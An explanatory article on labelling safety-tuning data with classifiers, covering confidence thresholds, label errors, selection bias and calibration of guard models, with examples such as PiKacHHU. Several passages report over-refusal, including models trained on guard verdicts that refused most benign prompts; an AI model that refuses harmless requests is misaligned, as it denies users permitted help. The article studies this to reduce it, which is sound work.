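# Labelling safety training data with a classifier: confidence thresholds, label errors and bias

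## What it means to label safety training data with a classifier

In safety tuning, which follows pretraining, developers teach a language model to refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones. To tell the two apart, they often use a safety classifier, a second model that labels text as harmful or harmless. The classifier can be a small model trained for this purpose or a large language model given suitable instructions. Many developers keep only the labels that the classifier gives with high confidence.

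Qwen3Guard is a family of guard models, which are language models trained as safety classifiers, usually to screen a chatbot's inputs and outputs. Its training data includes the matched pair "How to make a bomb" and "How to make a cake". The Qwen Team generated such pairs so that the classifier would not learn to treat a verb like "make" as a sign of harm (*Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, 2025). *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) includes "Write a story where the main character commits suicide" among the requests a model should answer, but a company running a chatbot for teenagers could reasonably decide otherwise.

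The label determines which response the model is trained to give. If the bomb prompt is labelled harmful, the training example contains a refusal, and if the cake prompt is labelled harmless, it contains a recipe. For the story prompt, one label leads to a story and the other to an apology, and a model trained on the apology may well apologise for other fiction about death too. The Qwen Team has a separate "controversial" label for content like this, where harmfulness depends on context or on whose policy applies. Users of the guard model can choose whether to count such content as safe or unsafe, but a training example doesn't allow that choice because it contains only one response.

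A label is therefore right or wrong only against a written policy, so two developers with different policies can give the story prompt opposite labels without either making a mistake. Mu and colleagues use a content policy, which defines what counts as an unsafe request, and a behaviour policy, which sets out how the model should respond to one. Their behaviour policy allows for a "hard refusal" (a short apology and a statement that the model cannot help), a "soft refusal" (a more careful reply, for instance to someone who talks of self-harm) and compliance.

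### Two forms of safety tuning

In supervised fine-tuning, the developer supplies a prompt and the response the model should give, and training makes that response more probable. Preference training uses two responses to the same prompt, one "chosen" and one "rejected". Mu and colleagues follow the standard sequence, which starts with supervised fine-tuning, then fits a reward model to human rankings of responses, then trains the language model by reinforcement learning to score well on that model.

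Direct preference optimisation (DPO) leaves out the reward model. Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, give its loss for a prompt x, a chosen response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻ as the average over all pairs of

−log σ( β [ log( p(y⁺|x) / r(y⁺|x) ) − log( p(y⁻|x) / r(y⁻|x) ) ] )

Here p is a response's probability under the model being trained, r is its probability under a fixed reference model, σ is the logistic function, and β is a constant that controls how strongly training penalises departures from the reference. The loss falls as the model makes the chosen response more likely and the rejected one less likely. If a labelling error swaps the two, training teaches the model to prefer the worse response.

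### What a label can attach to

A label on a *prompt* decides which behaviour the example teaches. Labelling a harmless prompt "harmful" teaches the model to refuse harmless requests. Labelling a harmful prompt "harmless" can put a harmful answer into the training set, if the source of the responses doesn't refuse. Mu and colleagues compared automatic labels with human ones on their safety prompts. The two agreed on 96% of the prompts the automatic method marked for soft refusal, 90% of those marked for hard refusal, and 85% of those marked for compliance.

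A label on a *response* records whether the text contains anything harmful, not whether it is a good answer, so a refusal to give a cake recipe counts as safe. The Qwen Team saw the effect of this when it used Qwen3Guard's verdicts as the only reward in reinforcement learning. Measured without its step-by-step reasoning mode, the trained model's refusal rate rose from 12.9% to 96.6%. The test set had 2,000 harmful prompts and 210 benign ones, so if the rate covers the whole set, the model must have refused at least 135 of the benign prompts. This could have happened without any classifier errors, because the reward measured only safety.

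A label on a pair of responses only ranks them. PKU-SafeRLHF, a widely used preference dataset, marks the safer response as chosen, even if both are harmful. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF, "rejected" can mean that a response was less helpful, which often makes it the safer one. Kumar and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini judge each response separately, and it classified 82.2% of the chosen responses in PKU-SafeRLHF as unsafe and 87.2% of the rejected responses in HH-RLHF as safe. Some of those judgements are wrong, but the percentages are far too large for mistakes alone to explain. A developer who reads "chosen" as "safe" will train a model towards harmful text, even though the labels were correct for their original purpose.

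A developer may use a classifier earlier, in pretraining, to label *documents* and filter harmful text out of the corpus. A false "harmful" label can remove a toxicology chapter, and a false "harmless" label leaves in text that the developer meant to remove. Neither error directly determines a refusal or an answer, so the effect on the finished model is harder to trace.

### Why developers use classifiers

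The most obvious reason to label data with a classifier is that it costs less than human labelling. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues, 2026) compared human and machine labels for training detectors of anti-immigrant hostility in German TikTok comments. A human label cost $0.083 and a GPT-5.2 label about $0.001. Labelling 25,974 comments with GPT-5.2 cost $28; human labels would have cost over $2,100. Detectors trained on the full set of GPT-5.2 labels also outperformed those trained on the smaller human-labelled set, but only when GPT-5.2's instructions split the judgement into the same two questions that the human annotators had answered. Hate-speech detection is related to safety tuning, but the cost gap probably carries over more readily than the accuracy result.

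The volume of data is another reason to use a classifier. Qwen3Guard's training set has more than 1.19 million samples. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026) describes how the team behind the Apertus language model had volunteers label samples of its fine-tuning data, used those samples to choose among several classifiers, and then labelled the whole dataset with the chosen one, which was built on Qwen3-32B. Mu and colleagues point out that human labels go out of date when policies change, and that relabelling is slow and expensive.

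Labelling by hand also affects the people who do the reading. TIME magazine reported that Kenyan workers at the outsourcing company Sama spent months classifying hate speech, violence and descriptions of sexual abuse for OpenAI, for less than $2 an hour. One of them, Richard Mathenge, spoke of "serious trauma".

Human labels are an imperfect standard, at least for prompts like the suicide story. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.55 for agreement among people on prompts that a strong guard model had misclassified, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) examines cases where language models acting as annotators disagreed. It attributes some disagreements to failures to do the task, such as judging the prompt when the question was about the response, some to gaps in the policy, and some to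 real differences in values, for example over sexual content. More careful labelling would help with the task failures but do little about the differences in values.

### The terms, with examples

Suppose a developer has 1,000 prompts, of which 200 are harmful and 800 harmless. The developer labels them with a classifier and keeps only predictions with confidence of at least 0.9, which leaves 700 prompts. The classifier labels 100 of these harmful, 95 correctly, and 600 harmless, 590 correctly.

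| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | The probability or score the classifier gives to the label it predicts | 0.97 for "harmful" on the bomb prompt |
| Threshold | The confidence below which the developer does not use a prediction as a label | At 0.9, a story prompt with a score of 0.6 gets no label |
| Coverage | The share of examples that pass the threshold, overall or within one class or group | 700 of 1,000, or 70% |
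| Precision | Of the examples with a given label, the share that deserve it | 95 of the 100 labelled harmful, or 95% |
| Recall | Of the examples that deserve a label, the share that receive it | 95 of the 200 harmful prompts, or 47.5% |
| Over-refusal | Refusing a harmless request | The trained model declines to explain how to kill a Python process |
| Harmful compliance | Answering a request that the model should have refused | The trained model gives instructions for a bomb |

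Recall is so low here mainly because of the threshold. The classifier mislabelled only 10 harmful prompts as harmless, but another 95 fell short of the 0.9 threshold and were dropped. Reports often combine precision and recall into F1, their harmonic mean. The Qwen Team labelled data by a vote among several of its models and reports an F1 above 0.9 for that vote against human labels. The definitions above do not assume that the classifier is calibrated, i.e. that it is right nine times in ten when its confidence is 0.9.

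### Where the threshold comes from

Keeping only confident predictions is a practice that comes from self-training and is much older than safety tuning. *Self-Training* (Amini, Feofanov and colleagues, 2022) describes self-training as one of the earliest approaches to learning from a small labelled set and a large unlabelled one. The developer trains a classifier on the labelled examples, uses it to predict labels for the rest, adds the most confident predictions to the training set as if they were true, and trains again, repeating until no remaining example qualifies. These predicted labels are called pseudo-labels. The pseudo-label of an example x is the class c with the highest predicted probability p(c|x), and the example enters the training set only if that probability reaches a threshold τ.

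The threshold was meant to keep out wrong labels, on the assumption that a classifier makes most of its mistakes close to the boundary between classes, where its confidence is low. A wrong pseudo-label is especially harmful in self-training because the next classifier trains on it and becomes more confident in the same mistake, an effect known as confirmation bias. *Rescuing Discarded Boundary Samples in Semi-Supervised Learning* (2026) lists later image methods that varied the rule. FixMatch uses a single fixed threshold, FlexMatch uses one that adapts to each class, and FreeMatch uses one that adjusts itself.

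Amini and colleagues warn that a very high threshold relies too much on confidence scores, which may be biased because the classifier was trained on few labelled examples. *CoVar* (2026), which studies image tasks, makes the related point that a confident pseudo-label can be wrong.

Safety labelling uses the same confidence filter as self-training, but the classifier usually labels data for a different model, one that writes text, so its errors need not compound from round to round. The errors still enter that model's training data, and the threshold is still justified only if they are concentrated among low-confidence labels.

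### Wrong labels and unrepresentative examples

In the invented pool, 15 of the 700 kept labels are wrong, a label error rate of about 2%. There is also selection bias, because harmful prompts made up 20% of the original pool but make up only 15% of the kept prompts (105 of 700, by true class). Correcting all 15 labels would not change that share. The harmful prompts that remain may also be the blatant ones, with many like the bomb prompt and none like the story prompt.

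Reducing label errors can introduce bias. *Rethinking Self-training for Semi-supervised Landmark Detection* (2024), on locating facial features in images, observes that selecting confident pseudo-labels reduces errors from noisy labels but also introduces data bias.

In *Label-Efficient Learning for Ground-Based Sky-Image Classification*, Bou Dagher, Bu-Dager and Zegarlinski (2026) trained a classifier on between 1% and 40% of 10,000 labelled images, then used it to label the rest, keeping only labels that met a confidence threshold of 0.95. The classifier kept 34.5% to 66.6% of the remaining images, and 94.6% to 97.7% of the kept labels matched the true labels, which had been withheld from it. Clear skies were over-represented among the kept images at every setting, and mixed clouds, the hardest class, were under-represented. Adding the kept images to the training data barely changed accuracy,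 with differences between −0.65 and +0.12 percentage points compared with a model that had the same amount of further training on the original labels alone.

Bou Dagher and colleagues conclude that the problem came more from which images were selected than from wrong labels. That seems right but incomplete, because they also tried the reverse approach, using true labels for the images the classifier was least sure of, and overall accuracy again barely improved. This may be partly because their starting model was already close to the best it could do.

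In safety tuning, the clearest case of the same kind involves human rankings and no threshold. The first model that Mu and colleagues trained on human safety data refused every harmless prompt in their evaluation set. They traced this to the make-up of the data. Only a third of the examples for harmless prompts included a bad response, so the reward model was trained on three times as many good refusals as bad ones. Their account doesn't suggest that the rankings were wrong, and the safety data made up only 1% of the reward model's training set. They fixed the problem by going through the harmless prompts and replacing one of the weaker responses with a refusal, so that the training data included refusals ranked low as well as high.

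## How a classifier-labelled safety dataset is built

Mu and colleagues found the imbalance in their human rankings only after training a model on them, but it had arisen much earlier, when annotators were collecting responses to rank. Errors in a safety dataset often stay hidden for several steps. Most pipelines include some version of each step below, though developers merge or reorder them.

| Step | What goes in | What comes out |
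|---|---|---|
| Write the policy | The developer's decisions about what the model should refuse | Categories of content, each with a required kind of response |
| Label a small set by hand | A few hundred examples and the policy | Trusted labels |
| Choose or train the classifier | Candidate classifiers and the trusted labels | One classifier and an estimate of its accuracy |
| Score the pool | Unlabelled prompts, responses or pairs | A label for each, usually with a score |
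| Apply a keep rule | The scored pool | A smaller labelled set |
| Attach the target response | Labelled prompts | Prompts with responses, or preference pairs |
| Rebalance | The labelled examples | A deliberate mix of classes and categories |
| Audit | The finished dataset | An estimate of the errors and gaps that remain |

### From the policy to a classifier

The example policy that Mu and colleagues wrote for their experiments covers erotic content, hate speech, criminal advice and self-harm. It divides each area into categories, some of which exist only to mark where refusals should stop. For instance, the model should answer a user who asks it to classify a text about harmful material.

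Annotators use their own judgement in cases the policy doesn't cover. In one of the team's experiments, some annotators ranking replies to self-harm prompts favoured those that gave a US suicide hotline number, which doesn't help users in other countries. A classifier tuned on those rankings would probably reproduce the preference, and comparing its output with the same annotators' labels would not reveal the problem.

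The hand-labelled set can be small. Mu and colleagues (2024) used 518 responses: 268 to prompts the model should comply with, 132 to prompts that called for a hard refusal and 118 to prompts that called for a soft one. A language model generated the responses to order so that the set would cover a wide range of categories and faults. For each response, the researchers then labelled a series of statements, which they call propositions, as true or false. Examples include that the response contains a short apology, that it criticises the user's request, or that it complies with at least part of the request.

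They split the judgement up this way because they had found that language models are more accurate when judging narrow statements than when rating a whole response against a long policy. Simple rules then combine the narrow judgements into a ranking of responses. For a prompt that calls for a hard refusal, a brief apology and refusal ranks highest, a refusal that scolds the user ranks lower, and a response that complies ranks lowest.

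The researchers used the 518 labels to tune the grader, the language model that judges the propositions. They rewrote its instructions by hand until its answers agreed well with their own labels. The grader answers "yes" or "no" for each proposition, and the probabilities of those two words give an estimate of how likely the proposition is to be true. Average accuracy rose with model size. The smallest of four models scored 43.8%, below the 50% expected from random guessing on yes-or-no questions. The next two scored 68.1% and 74.8%, and the largest, which was comparable in size to GPT-4, scored 93.6%.

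The 93.6% figure is probably somewhat too high, because the team measured it on the same 518 responses it had used to tune the instructions. Responses written to display a particular fault may also be easier to judge than those a model produces in ordinary use.

The Apertus team, which published its account in 2026, chose its classifier by comparing candidates against volunteers' labels on samples of the fine-tuning data. This has an advantage over using a synthetic set, because it measures accuracy on the same kind of text the classifier will label. The resulting estimate is slightly too high, because the classifier that scores best on a sample usually does so partly by luck.

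It is hard to predict which classifier will agree most with human labels. Kumar and colleagues tested four classifiers on 200 responses that two of the researchers had labelled as safe or unsafe. GPT-4o-mini agreed with the human labels on 93.0% of responses, Claude Haiku 4.5 on 91.0%, Llama Guard 2 on 84.5% and Claude Sonnet 5 on 82.0%. Sonnet 5 came last even though it is much newer than GPT-4o-mini. It may have applied the instructions more strictly or more loosely than the researchers did, which would make it a poor classifier for their policy but perhaps a good one for a different policy.

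### Scoring the pool and deciding what to keep

A classifier often influences the dataset before the developer sets any threshold, because it helps find the prompts. Mu and colleagues used a moderation model, which detects requests for unsafe content, to assemble about 6,700 conversations. Some end in an unsafe request, and others end in an ordinary request or a harmless one close to the boundary between safe and unsafe. This kind of search favours harmful requests that the moderation model already recognises, and a high threshold later cannot recover the ones it missed.

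Once the pool has labels, the keep rule determines which of them the developer will trust. *Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models* (2025) uses a score cutoff and keeps prompts that score at least 0.8 for relevance to safety. A cutoff is attractive because the developer can adjust it and see how many examples remain. But the number is only meaningful for a particular scorer, and what the score measures is worth checking. A question about how to store bleach away from children is highly relevant to safety but harmless, so a relevance cutoff selects prompts for safety tuning without determining which of them the model should refuse.

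Kumar and colleagues took a plain verdict of "safe" or "unsafe" from a prompted judge. This rule keeps borderline examples in the dataset, but a verdict the judge could easily have reversed counts as much as an obvious one, and the developer has no confidence threshold to adjust if the labels prove too noisy. Other developers ask several judges and take the majority verdict. Mu and colleagues used both probabilities and yes-or-no verdicts. They fed the grader's probabilities directly into the reward during training, but for evaluation they converted them to yes or no, with cutoffs chosen to fit the 518 hand-labelled responses. Those cutoffs are based on evidence, unlike an untested round number such as 0.8.

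A judge can also output its confidence in words. In *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) used a rule based on this kind of confidence rating to remove safety data from a training set. They had found that language models often misreport a document whose claims conflict with what the models learned in training, for instance by reversing its claims in a summary. To test whether safety training contributes to this, they used the data and methods of Tulu 3, a publicly released recipe for training a language model after pretraining. They trained two versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, one on the full data and one without the safety examples.

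The judge was Qwen3-32B. For each conversation it produced a short reason, a confidence of "low", "medium" or "high", and a label. The label was 1 if the assistant's response showed safety behaviour, such as refusing, warning or steering the user towards something safer, and 0 if it did not. The judge was instructed not to go by topic, so a factual answer about how a poison works should get a 0, and a refusal to discuss the poison should get a 1.

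Zahraei and colleagues kept an example only if the judge labelled it 0 with high confidence. This removed everything the judge labelled as safety behaviour, along with every apparently ordinary example on which its stated confidence was low or medium. This one-sided filter suits the experiment, because a stray refusal left in the data does more damage than the loss of an ordinary question. It would suit a developer building a safety-tuning set much less well, because that developer needs confident examples of both kinds and some difficult ones. With only three confidence levels, a developer who finds "high" too lax also can't set a stricter threshold.

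Because the filter shrank the dataset, the team duplicated surviving examples at random until each part of the data was back to its original size. The two models could then train for the same number of steps with the same settings, so the amount of training could not explain a difference in their behaviour. If a filter keeps a share f of the examples, each remaining example appears 1/f times on average in the restored set, or 1.25 times if the filter keeps 80%. The copies do not restore the dataset's variety, so a topic that the filter removed is still missing.

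The filter removed much of the model's safety behaviour. Its average score on safety tests fell from 88.2 to 49.6 after supervised fine-tuning, and from 80.1 to 48.4 after DPO. Scores on general capability tests also fell, from 67.4 to 59.5 and from 64.3 to 59.1. These capability drops, which Zahraei and colleagues call modest, are larger than one would expect from a filter that removed only refusals and warnings. Some of the loss may come from useful examples that the judge labelled wrongly or with too little confidence, and some from the repetition, but the experiment does not separate the two.

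Unfaithfulness on safety topics fell by less than the safety scores did. The team measured unfaithfulness as how much more often a model reported a claim faithfully when the claim agreed with its training than when it conflicted. Removing the safety data reduced this difference from 17.1 to 14.9 percentage points after supervised fine-tuning and from 40.4 to 32.9 after DPO.

Preference pairs can also be filtered with a margin rule, which uses the difference between the two responses' scores. It can therefore reject a pair in which both responses are clearly safe but neither is much better than the other. In a later experiment on correcting the same problem, Zahraei and colleagues filtered pairs of faithful and unfaithful summaries with a small reward model and a margin threshold of 0.3, and trained on 1,119 pairs.

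### Responses, balance and checks

Mu and colleagues then generated four responses to each labelled prompt by instructing a model trained only to be helpful. For a prompt that called for a hard refusal, they wanted one ideal refusal, two refusals with randomly chosen faults (such as a judgemental tone or a sentence that did not follow from the conversation) and one response that contained the forbidden content. The grader, the moderation model and other filters checked each response for the intended traits, and the pipeline regenerated any that lacked them. The ideal responses also served as examples for supervised fine-tuning.

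Regenerating a response that fails a check takes some computing time but, unlike discarding it, keeps the prompt in the dataset. However, regenerating doesn't correct a wrong label on the prompt. If a classifier has marked a harmless question for refusal, the pipeline will keep generating responses until it gets a brief, polite refusal, even though the question should have been answered.

The next step is to rebalance the classes, because filters seldom remove the same share of each. In their main experiments, Mu and colleagues used equal numbers of prompts for hard refusal and for compliance, counted by the human labels. The automatic labels disagreed with some of these, which made the mix slightly uneven by that count, but the team left it unchanged so that all its models would see the same prompts. When the team varied the ratio, the trained model became either safer and more prone to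 over-refusal, or less safe and less prone to it. Raising the number of soft-refusal prompts from about a quarter of the number of compliance prompts to roughly the same number improved the style of the soft refusals without hurting the other safety measures.

The audit needs labels from outside the pipeline, usually from people who read a sample, because a classifier run again on its own output will mostly repeat its mistakes. Mu and colleagues faced a version of this problem because they used the same grader to help screen the training responses, supply part of the reward during training and score the finished models. They acknowledge that this could produce correlated errors. As a check, team members who knew the policy well judged responses from three models without knowing which model had produced each one.

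Human and automatic evaluation gave similar results on over-refusal. The model trained on human safety data complied with 84.7% of harmless prompts in the human evaluation and 84.4% in the automatic one, although the two used different prompts. The results differed more on unsafe content. For the model trained with the grader, the human evaluators found 97.3% of responses free of disallowed content, compared with 94.0% in the automatic evaluation. If the grader had systematically scored the model it helped to train too leniently, the automatic figure would probably be the higher one.

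### PiKacHHU, a worked example

Kumar and colleagues built PiKacHHU by filtering PKU-SafeRLHF and HH-RLHF, the two preference datasets whose "chosen" and "rejected" labels did not mean "safe" and "unsafe". They wanted pairs for DPO, and kept a pair only if GPT-4o-mini labelled the chosen response "safe" and the rejected one "unsafe". Their policy covered dangerous content, hate speech, sexually explicit material and harassment. The source datasets already contained the responses, so the team did not have to write any.

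The filter kept 6,962 of 43,452 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF (16.0%) and 3,969 of 49,388 from HH-RLHF (8.0%). In total, it kept 10,931 of 92,840 pairs (11.8%).

The filter discarded most PKU-SafeRLHF pairs because both responses were unsafe. The judge labelled 82.2% of the chosen responses unsafe, so 17.8% of the pairs had a safe one. The filter kept the 16.0% in which the chosen response was safe and the rejected one unsafe, which leaves 1.8% in which both were safe. Since 2.1% of the rejected responses were safe, another 0.3% of the pairs had a safe rejected response and an unsafe chosen one. Both responses were unsafe in the other 81.9%. The same subtraction works for HH-RLHF, where 6.6% of the chosen responses were unsafe and 87.2% of the rejected ones were safe.

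| Chosen response | Rejected response | PKU-SafeRLHF | HH-RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Unsafe (kept) | 16.0% | 8.0% |
| Safe | Safe | 1.8% | 85.4% |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | 81.9% | 4.8% |
| Unsafe | Safe | 0.3% | 1.8% |

Labelling one response as the safer of two doesn't establish that it is safe, or that the other is unsafe. Most of PKU-SafeRLHF was removed because both responses were unsafe, and most of HH-RLHF was removed because both were safe.

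By the judge's verdicts, only about 0.3% of the pairs in PKU-SafeRLHF were the wrong way round, so Kumar and colleagues overstate their result when they call the dataset's safety labels "effectively inverted". Their example does fit that description. A user asks how to hide a licence plate in order to steal petrol, the chosen response discusses where to hide the plate, and the rejected one only asks whether anything would actually help. In their example from HH-RLHF, a user asks for Senator Elizabeth Warren's home address, and the annotator preferred "Sure, what's your question?" to a polite refusal. Neither response gives the address, so a judge would probably label both safe and the filter would drop the pair. Dropping it is sensible, because training on it would teach the model to prefer a cheerful opening to a refusal.

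All of these percentages depend on GPT-4o-mini's accuracy. The team compared judges on 200 responses, of which GPT-4o-mini had labelled 100 safe and 100 unsafe. Researchers who labelled the same responses without seeing its labels agreed with 99 of the unsafe labels and 87 of the safe ones. If GPT-4o-mini also mislabelled unsafe responses as safe more often than the reverse in the source datasets, the true share of unsafe chosen responses in PKU-SafeRLHF is higher than 82.2%, and the true share of safe rejected responses in HH-RLHF is lower than 87.2%.

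Each pair that the team kept also relies on a "safe" verdict for its chosen response. If 13% of those verdicts were wrong, about 1,400 of the 10,931 chosen responses would be unsafe. This is a rough estimate, because the 200 responses were answers to safety benchmarks, and the error rate on text from the source datasets could be higher or lower.

The same leniency would have made the filter discard usable pairs. It dropped about 42,000 pairs from HH-RLHF because the judge labelled both responses safe. If the rejected response was unsafe in 5% of those pairs, the filter wrongly dropped about 2,100, more than half the number it kept from that dataset.

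Kumar and colleagues then checked what the dataset contained, again with GPT-4o-mini. Hate, harassment and violence accounted for 27.4% of the training prompts and illegal activity for 26.1%, but fraud for only 2.5% and malware and cyberattacks for 2.1%. Another 10.6% were not clearly harmful. Categories that each made up less than 5% of the training prompts accounted for 39% of the safety benchmark prompts. Models trained with ordinary DPO gave harmful responses to 29.7% of the benchmark prompts in those rare categories and to 16.5% of the others. The categories may have been just as rare in the source datasets, so the filter did not necessarily cause the imbalance.

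Some prompts appeared in more than one pair, so a random split could have put the same prompt in both the training set and the test set. Removing the overlaps eliminated between 263 and 282 pairs, depending on the model, and left about 7,400 for training.

Kumar and colleagues did not train a model on the unfiltered pairs, so it is harder to say whether the filter improved the trained models. The nearest comparison comes from their second dataset, built from BeaverTails, where annotators had labelled individual responses as safe or unsafe. The team could therefore pair safe and unsafe responses to the same prompt without reinterpreting a ranking. They allowed at most 50 pairs per prompt and ended up with 45,175 pairs, about four times as many as in PiKacHHU.

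The larger dataset produced less safe models. With ordinary DPO, the Llama model gave harmful responses to 72.2% of benchmark prompts after training on BeaverTails and to about 22% after training on PiKacHHU. For the Qwen model, the figures were 58.5% and about 38%. The trained models also ranked only about 63% of held-out pairs correctly on BeaverTails, against about 89% on PiKacHHU. Kumar and colleagues take this as a sign that the BeaverTails pairs are noisier. That is plausible, but the BeaverTails pairs came from only 4,617 prompts, nearly ten pairs per prompt, and the narrower range of requests could account for some of the difference.

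## What a confidence score measures and when it can be trusted

Kumar and colleagues used only their judge's verdicts, but many classifiers can also output a confidence score. Classifiers compute this score in different ways, and a 0.9 from one can be much less reliable than a 0.9 from another.

### Where the number comes from

A classifier trained for the task turns the text into a list of numbers and computes from it one raw score, called a logit, for each label. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *UniGuard*, describe a guard model that works this way. A function called softmax then converts the logits into probabilities. With two labels, whose logits are z₁ for "harmful" and z₀ for "harmless", it gives

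p(harmful) = exp(z₁) / ( exp(z₁) + exp(z₀) ) = σ(z₁ − z₀)

where σ is the logistic function, as in the DPO loss. Only the difference between the logits matters. A difference of 2.2 gives a probability of 0.90, and a difference of 4.6 gives 0.99. Training pushes up the probability of whichever label the training data contains, so the score depends on that data and on the people or models that labelled it.

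Most guard models are language models that write their verdict as a word. *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) calculates their confidence by applying softmax to only the logits of the two verdict words, for instance "safe" and "unsafe". The score therefore ignores the probability of every other word. Suppose a prompted model gives "unsafe" a probability of 0.09, "safe" 0.01, and words that would begin a refusal or an explanation the other 0.90. The rescaled score for "unsafe" is 0.9, although the model was unlikely to give either verdict. The problem is probably smaller for guard models, because their training makes them answer with a verdict word almost every time.

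A prompted model can also write its confidence as text, like the "low", "medium" or "high" that Zahraei and colleagues requested from Qwen3-32B. A written "95%" need not match the probability the model gave its verdict. *ProbGuard* (2026), which estimates the risk that a model's response will turn out unsafe, lists stated confidence as a separate method from P(True), the probability a model gives to its own answer being true. Written confidence may still be the only kind available when an interface does not return token probabilities. Pham and colleagues could not measure calibration for GPT-5.2 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 for this reason.

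A developer who replaces one kind of classifier with another therefore can't reuse the old threshold. Similarly, Liu and colleagues left commercial moderation services out of their study because those services' scores can't simply be read as probabilities.

Things other than harm also affect scores. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) paired each of 250 safe responses first with a safe prompt and then with an unsafe one. The guard models had to judge only the response, so their verdicts should have stayed the same. With the unsafe prompt, the share of responses labelled unsafe rose by 42.4 percentage points for Qwen3Guard and by 30.8 for WildGuard, another widely used guard model. It hardly changed for ShieldGemma and NemoGuard, which use separate instructions for prompts and responses. Sensitivity to the prompt is a problem for safety tuning because a good refusal is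 a safe response to an unsafe prompt.

A classifier's score can also change with wording alone. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) reports that Llama Guard 3 gave different safety scores to replies that expressed the same agreement in different words, and that smaller guard models were even less consistent.

### Calibration and how to measure it

A classifier is perfectly calibrated if, for every value p, a share p of the predictions it makes with confidence p are correct. No finite dataset has enough predictions at exactly 0.93 to check this, so researchers group predictions into bands. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across the bands, weighted by how many predictions each band holds:

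ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × | accuracy_b − confidence_b |

Here n_b is the number of predictions in band b, N is the total number of predictions, and confidence_b is the average confidence within the band. The table applies the formula to the invented pool of 1,000 prompts from earlier. In that pool, 700 prompts passed the 0.9 threshold, and 685 of those had correct labels. The bands start at 0.5 because the more probable of two labels always has a probability of at least 0.5.

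| Confidence band | Prompts | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap | Gap × share of prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 100 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 200 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.15 | 0.030 |
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 700 | 0.99 | 0.979 | 0.011 | 0.008 |

The ECE is 4.3%. Most of it comes from the middle band, which the developer throws away. Suppose instead that the two lower bands were perfectly calibrated and only 650 of the top 700 labels were correct. The ECE would still be 4.3%, but the training set would contain 50 wrong labels instead of 15. For someone who filters by confidence, accuracy above the threshold matters more than the ECE, which averages over all bands.

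A classifier can also have a low ECE without being useful. Of the prompts in the pool, 80% are harmless, so a classifier that labelled every prompt "harmless" with confidence 0.8 would have an ECE of zero.

Two other measures compare each prediction directly with its true label. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability of harm and the true label, coded as 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless. Negative log-likelihood (NLL) is the average of −log(p), where p is the probability the classifier gave to the true label. NLL penalizes confident errors much more heavily. A wrong prediction at confidence 0.9 adds 0.81 to the Brier sum and 2.3 to the NLL sum, whereas one at 0.999 adds about 1.0 and 6.9.

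### The 2024 study of guard models

In October 2024, Liu and colleagues measured the calibration of nine openly available guard models on 12 public benchmarks. All nine could label responses, and six could also label prompts. Because the guards used different categories of harm, the researchers reduced every label to safe or unsafe. They computed ECE over 15 confidence bands.

On prompts, average ECE ranged from 14.4% for WildGuard to 28.5% for the original Llama Guard. On responses, it ranged from 11.4% for MD-Judge to 28.0% for a classifier from the HarmBench project. The researchers describe anything above 10% as poor calibration, so even the guards with the lowest averages were poorly calibrated.

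Six of the nine models were overconfident. For Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, most predictions on one large set of test prompts had confidence above 0.9. A threshold of 0.9 would have kept most of the labels on that set, probably including many wrong ones. Averages also hid large differences between benchmarks. WildGuard's ECE was 4.4% on a set of 100 plainly harmful prompts and 33.8% on OpenAI's moderation dataset.

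The researchers then used jailbreak prompts, which attackers write or generate by computer to get past a model's safety training. ECE ranged from 34.9% to 69.3% on these prompts and from 12.1% to 30.8% on the responses to them. The researchers suggest that jailbreaks make prompts look very unlike ordinary text but change the responses less.

WildGuard's result here is hard to explain. It had the lowest ECE on jailbreak prompts, 34.9%, and an F1 of 92.8%. That F1 means at most 13.4% of its labels can be wrong, so overconfidence alone could not produce a 34.9-point gap between confidence and accuracy. Either WildGuard was badly underconfident on many of the prompts, or one of the figures is wrong.

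Calibration also depended on which model wrote the response. One HarmBench classifier had an expected calibration error of 3.0% on responses from Qwen and 30.1% on responses from Solar. These groups were small, with 62 and 45 responses, and 45 responses spread over 15 confidence bands will show sizeable gaps between confidence and accuracy by chance. Still, one threshold may not give the same accuracy across a pool that mixes text from several models.

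### Newer guard models

Guards released since then are often better at separating harmful text from harmless text, but their confidence scores are still unreliable. Lek and colleagues tested 12 existing guard models in 2026, alongside their own LLaDA-Guard. The ranking column below gives the area under the precision-recall curve, which measures how well a guard's scores rank harmful examples above harmless ones, regardless of the cutoff. That column averages results from six benchmarks. The other columns also include a seventh, which contains only harmless prompts.

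| Guard model | Ranking (higher is better) | ECE | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 94.1 | 13.8% | 0.48 |
| WildGuard 7B | 92.7 | 10.9% | 0.48 |
| LLaDA-Guard 8B | 92.7 | 8.8% | 0.33 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 87.3 | 9.5% | 0.47 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 84.1 | 12.7% | 1.69 |
| Granite Guardian 2B | 81.4 | 25.8% | 0.63 |

Qwen3Guard ranks examples best but is worse calibrated than several weaker guards. Llama Guard 4 has a lower ECE than Qwen3Guard but more than three times the NLL, which suggests that Llama Guard 4 makes some of its errors with extreme confidence. LLaDA-Guard has the lowest ECE and NLL, although its developers ran the comparison. Unlike the other guards, it estimates how probable the text is under the label "unsafe" and under the label "safe", and compares the two to get its score.

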